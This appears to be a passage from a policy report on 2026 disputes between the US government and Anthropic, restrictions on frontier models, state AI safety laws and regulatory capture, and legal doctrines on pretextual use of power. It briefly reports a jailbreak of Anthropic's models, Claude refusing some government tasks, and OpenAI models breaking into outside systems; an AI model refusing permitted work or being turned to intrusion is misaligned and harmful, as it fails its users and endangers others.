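This conflict was ongoing when Lutnick sent his letter. On 5 June, a national security directive had told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. After the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The comment shows that a senior official saw the two disputes as connected, but it doesn't show why Lutnick acted.

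### Two rulings on the Pentagon's reasons

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. She found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism.

The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court the government backed away from that claim, because Anthropic has no access to the model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining justification was a lack of trust, which the Pentagon based largely on Anthropic's statements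 to the press.

Lin also thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fear. In this report's terms, Lin found that the fear was a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before declaring it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos.

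On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas the law behind the California case is narrower and requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a supplier can manipulate a product without bad motives, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

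The majority also saw the facts differently. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found "ample support" for the security concern. The judges noted that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users, and accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a critical defence system failing to respond. They held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on AI policy.

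The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound. The one the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency had been dissatisfied. But a military buyer doesn't have to wait for a failure in combat to worry about a supplier that trains its own limits into a product.

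The two courts interpreted different laws, so both can be right about what each law permits. Their views on motive are harder to reconcile. If the appeals court is right, the designation was less a pretext than an example of an official using a broadly worded law against sabotage to win a contract dispute. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson objected that Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

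On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably agree.

Neither ruling concerns the June order. Lin's finding makes a second act of retaliation easier to believe, but a different department issued that order and gave a different reason. The quick settlement doesn't rule out retaliation. The government argued in California that it would not have kept negotiating with Anthropic if it had wanted to punish the company's speech. Lin replied that officials might well have punished Anthropic publicly and then quietly made a deal.

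### What the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol show

On 26 June, the day the government partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI said it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration, about 20 at first, could use the model, and that OpenAI didn't name them. OpenAI said the model did not cross its own threshold for cyber risk. It called the arrangement temporary and said this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default.

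This is the best evidence that the administration's worry about hacking extended beyond Anthropic. OpenAI had no comparable public feud with the government, and its restriction was stricter in that it kept out most Americans as well as foreigners.

Officials still treated the two companies differently. They asked OpenAI to hold back an unreleased model, and OpenAI agreed after its chief executive spoke with Lutnick. Anthropic received a legal order, with the threat of criminal penalties, to withdraw a model already on sale. According to Sacks, officials had first made a request to Anthropic too. If he is right, the difference may be due to how each company responded.

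The timing also weakens the comparison. When Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. By the time it restricted Sol, critics had spent two weeks asking why it had singled out Anthropic. Officials may have been applying a consistent policy to the next powerful model, or may have extended the policy partly because of that criticism.

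OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 is a more revealing comparison because it was already public in June, and Anthropic said it could produce everything the reported jailbreak had. The government took no action against it. Security concerns could explain the difference. In the tests described earlier, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing working attacks, so officials may have worried more about what the jailbreak might produce next than about what it had produced so far, though they have not said so publicly.

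### What the public record can settle

The published letter and Kessler's testimony establish several facts:

- The order was far broader than the military-intelligence risk it cited.
- Commerce issued it without interagency review.
- The department withdrew it after negotiating commitments from Anthropic.

The government has not published a technical finding, so the record doesn't establish how serious the reported weakness was. When House members asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing unit. Days after the June executive order, officials had reportedly told that unit to stop publishing its evaluations.

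Sacks and Anthropic also describe the days before the order differently. Both accounts might be true, because a company could hear about a narrow weakness, judge it trivial and refuse to withdraw its main product. Krikorian disagrees, writing in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the accounts cannot both be true. They conflict mainly over how serious the weakness was, and a published test could settle that without showing attackers how the jailbreak worked.

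Even a published test would not establish why officials acted. Some may have welcomed the chance to act against Anthropic even if the weakness was serious, and others may have sincerely believed a trivial weakness was serious. On the public evidence, a real but poorly examined security concern seems at least as likely as retaliation, and both could easily have contributed to the order.

### The voluntary review after the order

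Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a different approach to dangerous models. Developers would voluntarily give the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. According to Chatham House, the administration had reportedly considered 90 days and cut the period after lobbying. The executive order divided testing among several national security bodies, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the central role.

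The administration imposed the first prominent restrictions, including those on Sol, before the framework was finished. OpenAI said it had accepted the limits while it worked with officials on the framework and on a repeatable process for future releases. John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, told The National that outsiders did not know what factors officials were using to decide who got access.

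In July Kessler called the executive order the current framework and said he expected more rules for frontier models. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the order's pathway.

In his June letter, Lutnick justified a licence requirement by the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain two particular models. A month later, Kessler presented the same power as a reason for every developer to join a voluntary scheme, a use Lutnick had not mentioned in the letter. Testing models before release is also a protective aim, so this is a milder change than charging Nvidia for export licences. But a developer that declines to take part now has reason to fear losing its foreign customers,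 and perhaps all its customers, whether or not its model is dangerous.

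## AI safety laws and the charge that they protect large developers

Officials issued the chip rules and the order against Fable 5 under broad powers they already had. California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws specifically for developers of frontier models. Some developers welcome such laws, and the three leading developers have each published a plan for a federal version, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Critics suspect these companies of wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

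The charge that AI safety laws protect large developers is an accusation of regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as occurring when a policy goes against the public interest because an industry influenced policymakers. A law doesn't meet this definition merely because it is bad or because companies lobbied for it. A company can capture a policy it sincerely believes in, since the definition doesn't include motive.

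In the economist George Stigler's classic account of regulatory capture, established companies support strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. Later writers also count it as capture when an industry weakens or prevents rules. The evidence for the two kinds differs, because large developers would ask for regulation in the first case and fight it in the second.

### How a safety rule can raise rivals' costs

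Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on testing and reports. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 million, 2 per cent for one earning $500 million and 0.1 per cent for one earning $10 billion. The smallest company may have to close, and if enough of its customers move to the largest, the largest gains even after paying its own $10 million. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It is less obvious than the ban on filled milk, which removed a competitor outright. A company can also benefit from it while complaining about the expense.

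Legislators can spare small companies by applying the law only to firms that earn more than $500 million, but the burden is then heaviest, relative to revenue, for challengers just above that threshold. If compliance costs $10 million, a company earning $501 million pays about 2 per cent of its revenue, roughly twenty times the share paid by a company earning $10 billion. A company earning $499 million would incur the full $10 million by winning another $2 million of business, so it has a reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger firm. The burden shrinks if the challenger keeps growing, falling to 0.5 per cent of revenue at $2 billion.

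How much this protects the largest company depends on a challenger's other costs. Ten million dollars is 1 per cent of a $1 billion research budget. One economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed dismissed concerns about such barriers because a single training run can cost a billion dollars anyway. But delay could matter more than money if a newcomer had to wait months for an approved tester.

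### Whom the state laws cover

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and counts as a large one if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up's total therefore includes the revenue of any parent company that controls it.

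Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller developers have to disclose basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. None of these requirements apply to a company that trains only smaller models, however much it earns.

Illinois uses the same two thresholds in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's law also requires more than $100 million in computing costs before a model counts, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

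Illinois comes closest to the invented example because it also requires a yearly outside audit. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts this duty in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later, so a new challenger has at least three months before it needs an auditor. Large developers also pay a "pro rata share" of the state's administrative costs. If that means equal shares, the fee is hardest on the smallest company that qualifies, but the bill doesn't specify how to divide the costs.

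Few companies are in that position now. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, a model just over the threshold may be well behind the best models. A fixed threshold will therefore serve less well each year the California legislature's aim of avoiding "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

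California partly addresses this by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes, though the legislature can ignore the recommendations. The $500 million threshold isn't indexed to inflation, so it will gradually apply to companies that are smaller in real terms.

For now the exemption helps some challengers. A developer that gives its model away and earns little can train at the frontier with only the basic duties, while OpenAI and Anthropic must meet the full set. A large developer writing the California law to protect itself would be unlikely to exempt such competitors from the full set. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

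### What Anthropic proposed in 2026

Anthropic published its own plan, the Advanced AI Framework, on 10 June 2026, the day after it released Fable 5. It asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a rigorous federal one, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The plan sets a lower computing threshold than the states do but exempts small developers completely (Anthropic, 2026).

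| | California and Illinois | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Company size | More than $500 million in total revenue | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Smaller developers above the compute line | Basic reports | No duties |

Research spending is a better predictor of a dangerous model than revenue, but the spending test also looks convenient for Anthropic because it would reach a well-funded challenger before it had much revenue. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would have covered companies with $100 million in revenue, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Anthropic later raised that figure to $500 million, which a company trying to burden its smaller rivals would have had no reason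 to do.

Covered developers would test their models for four categories of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted report and publish a review of it. Anthropic lists several ways a government agency could stop unsafe models, including fines, a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

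These powers could hurt Anthropic as much as anyone, which counts in its favour. Anthropic also suggests limits that would make favouritism harder. The agency could act only on specified violations, it would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. But Anthropic presents both the powers and the limits as options, so it hasn't committed to supporting any particular one.

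Two other parts of the plan deserve more suspicion. Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet, and it suggests that governments explore licensing them. If few evaluators get licences, established developers may book most of their time. Anthropic also wants channels for covered developers to report distillation to the government and to each other. Like its contractual ban on using Claude to build competing models, these channels would protect its business whether or not they made anyone safer.

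### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (OpenAI, 2025). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*, they included a ban on Chinese equipment and models that endanger privacy or security, for instance by exposing intellectual property to theft. The ban would apply in "Tier 1" countries, the trusted allies under the Diffusion Framework. The obvious target was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that OpenAI called "state-controlled" and whose cheap models competed with OpenAI's.

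OpenAI's safety argument was that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data when the authorities demand it. That is a reasonable worry when people type company secrets into DeepSeek's own service, but a poor reason to ban a downloaded copy running on a US hospital's own computers, because DeepSeek never receives that data. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, found it unclear whether OpenAI wanted to ban the service, the downloadable models or both.

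OpenAI was also open about competition. MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) quotes OpenAI's submission to the government as saying that DeepSeek showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". In the same submission, OpenAI complained about "overly burdensome" state laws. It was asking the government to restrict its foreign competitors and regulate OpenAI less, and commercial interest alone could explain both requests. A ban would also help OpenAI far more than a $10 million compliance cost would, because a Chinese rival could not regain access to the US market by spending more on safety.

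### The evidence for capture

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*, Thomas Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites his explanation that industries like AI are especially vulnerable because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who need expertise have to get it from people with a stake in the result. This argument is a good reason for caution, but it applies to almost any AI law, so it can't show that a particular law has been captured.

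To find more specific evidence, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for developers of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer the debate toward some problems and away from others. They mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

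Most of those experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought developers weren't seeking barriers to competition yet because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, and most of the experts did not think American policy had already been captured. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies exert influence than of what they want from it today.

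A former congressional staffer in the study suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. The state laws fit that motive uncomfortably well. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Still, writing workable practices into law is a sensible way to begin regulating, and it becomes capture only if the public needed stronger rules and companies prevented them.

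In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, describes a conflict of interest. He thinks many people in the industry hold their views on safety "very genuinely". But OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums, are seeking money from public investors and "don't have huge moats". The article cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed American models by only a little over four months. Von Thun worries that governments will let the companies form "a safety cartel".

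Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers called for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them on price. She believes they are worried about both safety and business. But OpenAI's models had broken into outside computer systems that July, which could also explain the timing, since it would make sincere people want to slow down.

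### The evidence against it

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a much stricter bill that California considered in 2024. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it was a reasonable candidate for a law that large developers might want because small ones couldn't afford to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened a working group that led to SB 53. The California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

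SB 1047 also had supporters who didn't work for the companies it would have regulated. They included two of the most influential researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the year before, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor. Their support is good evidence that the safety argument wasn't invented to protect OpenAI or Google. It doesn't rule out capture, because a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists needs sincere advocates as its Baptists. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates in that role.

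The industry's lobbying record, like its opposition to SB 1047, is evidence against the charge that safety laws protect large developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, says technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. Wei and colleagues also note that some accusations of capture come from companies and investors with interests of their own. For example, an investor in AI start-ups benefits if people believe that market leaders promote safety rules to hold back competitors.

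Competition can also loosen a company's restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If safety rules usually protected the company that adopts them, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to keep the pledge.

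But pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage because its competitors can carry on, whereas a law binds them all. A sincere developer would therefore prefer a law to a pledge it makes alone, and so would a developer that mainly wanted to slow its rivals. Before the change, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. The law is weaker than that suggests, because a large developer can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

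The evidence supports the fear of weak rules better than the fear of rules designed to keep newcomers out. OpenAI's request about Chinese models is the clearest exception. None of the evidence yet shows purpose drift, because the state laws are too new for their aim to have changed, and the companies' commercial interests were visible from the start.

### Separating sincere support from self-interest

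A company's public statements are poor evidence of its motives, since it would say much the same whether or not it was acting out of self-interest. The amendments it requests in private are better evidence. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Suppose Anthropic endorsed independent evaluation in public but asked a committee to limit what evaluators could publish. That would suggest it wanted credit for supporting the rule without the public scrutiny. If it instead fought for a specific power to block its own models, it would be hard to explain its support as self-interest.

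Another way to test a company's safety argument is to offer a narrower rule that addresses the stated danger equally well. OpenAI's worry about user data would justify a rule that restricts services that send data to China but allows downloaded models on local computers. Accepting that compromise would make OpenAI's privacy argument more believable. If OpenAI still wanted the downloadable models banned, it would need a different safety reason, perhaps that people can remove the models' refusals, and that reason would also apply to American open-weight models.

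The timing of a developer's calls for limits can help show whether it is sincere or self-interested if danger and competition move in different directions. Open-weight models are currently becoming both more capable and more competitive, so both kinds of developer would grow more worried about them. If those models became unprofitable to offer but no less dangerous, only the sincere developer would keep asking for limits.

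The laws' effects will be easier to observe than anyone's motives. If the laws raise rivals' costs enough to be a problem, companies should cluster just below $500 million in revenue, or sell themselves to larger firms as they approach that threshold. The engrossed Illinois bill would require the state, starting in 2027, to publish a list of the large developers that file disclosure statements. Researchers could then compare the cost of a first audit for the newest companies on the list with the cost for the biggest.

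## Stated reasons, expiry dates and outside review

In 1872 France made match manufacture a state monopoly. The new law required the state to buy out the existing factories, and the finance minister wanted to limit the cost. According to *Grands arrêts* (2017), the Académie de Versailles's study notes on French case law, he decided that the state owed nothing to factories without a valid permit. He asked the prefects, who represent the government in each department, to close those factories using their powers over dangerous and unhealthy workplaces.

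In April 1874 the prefect of the Oise declared that a match factory in Saintines had not legally existed since 1858. Its owner, Pariset, challenged the order. On 26 November 1875 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled it because the prefect had used a safety power to serve the state's finances. The court annulled similar orders against a factory in Angers the same day. That factory's owner, Laumonnier-Carriol, had argued that nobody had alleged a danger and that the state could close existing factories only after paying for them.

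The minister had told the prefects not to mention money or the 1872 law, so that each closure would seem to rest on public health alone. According to *De l'incompétence* (Revue générale du droit, 2020), a reprint of a nineteenth-century legal treatise, the court discovered the real reason because it had his written instructions and because the commerce ministry, not his, administered the workplace laws.

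French lawyers call this fault *détournement de pouvoir*, the diversion of a power from the purpose for which the law granted it. According to the treatise, a judge can ask whether a prefect was doing police work at all, but not how well he did it. Pariset's case involved both drift and pretext. A safety power under rules on unhealthy workplaces dating from 1810 had come to serve the treasury, and the order against his factory was a pretext from the day the prefect signed it.

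Pariset was lucky that the minister gave the instruction in writing rather than in person. The court could not summon officials or open its own inquiry into their motives, so proof had to come, as far as possible, from the administration's own papers.

The court also treated withdrawing a permit differently from refusing to grant one. The state had cancelled a man's permission to extract phosphate from a beach because it wanted to collect a higher fee from somebody else, and the court annulled the cancellation. But it regarded a new permit as a favour, so an applicant who was refused one could not challenge the official's motives. A similar distinction today would help a company if the government threatened to cancel its existing export licence unless it paid. It would be less help to a company that needed a new licence, as Nvidia did in 2025.

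### Which purpose predominates

Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies the same idea. The convention lets governments restrict some rights, but the restrictions may not be applied "for any purpose other than those for which they have been prescribed". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) says the drafters were applying the "theory of misapplication of power", which is in effect the French doctrine.

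The difficult cases are those with mixed motives. Georgian authorities detained Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, before his trial. According to Civil.ge's *ECHR Grand Chamber Ruling into Merabishvili's Pretrial Detention Case*, the European Court of Human Rights found in 2017 that the detention was justified at first, but that its main purpose later became getting information about unrelated cases, including one against the former president Mikheil Saakashvili.

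The European Court of Human Rights' *Overview of the Case-law of the ECHR 2017* explains that the judges decided a restriction violates Article 18 if the improper purpose was "predominant", meaning that it was the one that really drove the authorities. This was a middle position between letting a legitimate purpose excuse any other purpose and treating any improper purpose as a violation. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court, described the predominance test as an entirely new standard.

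The ruling is especially useful on purpose drift because it requires a restriction's chief purpose to remain the permitted one for as long as the restriction continues, not just when it begins. The judges look for a point at which another purpose took over. The court also no longer starts by presuming that governments act in good faith. It considers all the circumstances, including how determined the authorities were to pursue the other aim and whether the case fits a pattern of abuse.

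The test still allows a government that keeps a restriction mainly for security to gain some other advantage from it. That seems sensible, since few officials have only one motive, but nobody can measure which motive predominates. The court notes that it has rarely found a violation of Article 18. The article also binds only governments, so it doesn't help an engineer who suspects that a company's safety filter is meant to hinder competitors.

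### The contrived reason

American law addresses purpose by requiring government agencies to explain their decisions. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, then the commerce secretary, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the Supreme Court said the evidence showed that Ross's department had gone "to great lengths to elicit the request" from the Justice Department or any other willing agency (quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'*, 2019).

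SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* summarises the Court's holding that the citizenship question broke neither the Constitution's census clause nor the Census Act. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) adds that Ross's stated reason was reasonable and reasonably explained. The Court nevertheless voted five to four to send the decision back to his department, because the reason seemed contrived. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who said agencies owe the public "reasons that can be scrutinized by courts and the interested public".

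The census ruling matters for restrictions, even though a census question doesn't restrict anybody, because a plausible reason was not enough to save the decision. The Court defers much more to Congress. In the first Carolene Products case, it was willing to presume supporting facts that nobody had recorded.

The ruling is narrower than it sounds, because Roberts said that an agency typically may have both stated and unstated reasons. Mixed motives alone would not have invalidated Ross's decision. Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019) reports Justice Clarence Thomas's point in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action as pretextual. Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* reports the dissenters' warning that challengers would have a new way to attack agencies. That worry is fair, since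 a determined opponent can find an e-mail suggesting an unstated motive behind almost any decision.

The Court also left Ross free to try again with a better explanation. The administration gave up in July 2019, when it was running out of time to print the forms, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought this probably made the remaining lawsuits moot. An agency without a printing deadline could have taken the time to offer a reason that was either more honest or only better drafted.

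The Court applied the Administrative Procedure Act, from which most export-control decisions are exempt. Anthropic therefore could not have used the same argument against the June 2026 order.

### Purpose limitation in European data law

Under Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" stated in advance, and may not then process it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. This rule, called purpose limitation, is the closest thing in law to a direct ban on function creep.

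It doesn't forbid every new use. If the person hasn't consented and no specific law authorises the new use, Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether it is compatible:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, such as whether it reveals somebody's health or criminal record
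- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption

Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos data to look for misuse. Suppose it also searched that data for customers who were building a competing product. (Nothing suggests that it has.) Both uses involve checking customers' behaviour, so they are somewhat related. But a customer who accepts monitoring for cyberattacks would not expect a supplier to study its business plans, and the customer might lose access as a result. Encryption wouldn't help much, because Anthropic itself would be reading the data. For personal data covered by the GDPR, the new use would probably be incompatible with the original purpose.

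Companies can weaken data-protection law's purpose-limitation rule by stating a purpose so broad that nearly everything fits it. European data-protection authorities warned in 2013 that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague. People can complain to a regulator or go to court if they think an organisation has used their data outside its stated purpose, but the law gives them no right to challenge an AI filter's purpose merely because it blocks their requests.

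### What expiry dates have achieved

Evidence is mixed on sunset clauses, which seem the simplest remedy for drift because somebody has to defend the measure again or lose it. In 1974, after bombings in Birmingham killed 21 people, the British Parliament passed an emergency anti-terrorism act with "temporary" in its title, which would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it more than 25 years later. The threat from Northern Ireland was real for most of that time, so the renewals aren't evidence of drift, but the expiry date didn't keep the act temporary.

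Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act is a better example of why expiry dates are useful. It let investigators demand business records in terrorism and intelligence cases. Unlike section 213, which covered secret searches, it had an expiry date, and Congress extended it several times. Meanwhile the government was secretly using it to collect records of nearly everybody's telephone calls. Most Americans learned this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked documents.

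In January 2014 an independent federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Section 215 was next due to expire on 1 June 2015. Congress let it lapse for a day, then passed a law that renewed it but ended the bulk collection. The NSA stopped using the narrower replacement programme in 2019. Section 215 expired again in March 2020 and Congress did not revive it, though investigators could still use it in cases that had already begun.

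The earlier votes had the same kind of deadline and changed little, because most of the public and many members of Congress didn't know what they were renewing. Opponents could now cite the leak and the board's report, and the deadline meant Congress had to respond by a set date. The final lapse was less orderly. The two chambers had passed different versions of a renewal, and President Trump threatened to veto the Senate's. A sunset clause can end a measure because politicians disagree, even if nobody has decided that the measure is no longer needed.

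These are a few selected cases, so they can't show how often sunset clauses work, but they suggest that an expiry date does little without new information about the measure.

### Title 42

On 20 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered the rapid expulsion of migrants who arrived at the border without valid documents. It acted under a public-health law in Title 42 of the US Code. Border officers could expel people without giving them the usual chance to ask for asylum. The stated aim was to keep the virus from spreading in crowded border stations.

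The first order lasted 30 days, and the CDC renewed it for another 30. In May the agency removed the end date and promised to review the order every 30 days instead. A new version in August 2021 lengthened the interval to 60 days. These reviews were a much weaker check than an expiry date, because the order now continued unless the agency acted to end it, and the agency was reviewing its own work.

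The March 2020 order seems to have had mixed motives, though some people regard it as a pretext from the start. Advisers to President Trump had wanted to use public-health powers at the border before the pandemic, and Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's second most senior official, later told a House subcommittee that the evidence at the time did not support the order. But governments around the world were closing borders that month, and viruses spread easily in crowded cells.

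By early 2022 vaccines were widely available, and a federal appeals court wrote that the CDC's order looked in some respects like "a relic from an era with no vaccines". On 1 April the CDC announced that the order was no longer necessary and would end on 23 May. A group of states sued to keep it, largely because they expected more migrants and higher costs if it ended. A federal judge in Louisiana blocked the termination, ruling that the CDC should have asked for public comment first.

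In October the Biden administration extended the expulsions to Venezuelans, and in January 2023 to Cubans, Haitians and Nicaraguans, after Mexico agreed to accept them. The CDC had declared the measure unnecessary months before. The government was expanding its use of the policy while appealing against the Louisiana ruling that kept it in place. By then the expulsions were serving as immigration control, a clear case of purpose drift.

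In November 2022 another federal judge struck the policy down as arbitrary. The Supreme Court kept the policy in place while it considered whether the states could join the case. In a dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". The expulsions ended on 11 May 2023, when the national public-health emergency expired. By then officers had carried out about 2.8 million expulsions, including repeat expulsions of the same people.

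About two years after the order began, the CDC's reviews correctly concluded that the health danger no longer justified it. But the agency had no power to enforce that conclusion against people who wanted the order for another reason. An automatic end date might have worked better, because the states would then have needed a new decision that the health danger justified renewal.

### What exists for AI

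AI companies publish a great deal about their models, but much less that explains particular restrictions. Outsiders also have few ways to challenge those restrictions.

Developers publish system cards voluntarily, except where a law requires some of the contents. The Fable 5 card gave a reason for the limit on model development. A change log can show that a developer has revised a card, but it doesn't oblige the developer to defend the revision. When Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card, readers could see what it had removed only by comparing the versions. Anthropic's risk reports contain longer arguments about danger in general, including the reasoning behind the June limit, but they don't justify each filter.

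California's SB 53 comes close to what is needed. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use, but they don't have to give reasons for them. They must also give the public a way to contact them, but they don't have to answer complaints or reconsider restrictions. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

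The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. Those companies can file a complaint with the EU's AI Office if they think a developer has broken the rules. A European company might have complained that Anthropic's hidden limit kept it from understanding the product it was buying. Anthropic could have replied that its system card disclosed the limit in general terms, and the complaint might well have failed.

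In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could learn far more than outsiders can from a system card. But how much they help against purpose drift depends on what they are asked to examine. An evaluator whose job is to measure dangerous capabilities has no particular reason to check whether a filter blocks too many harmless requests or mainly inconveniences competitors.

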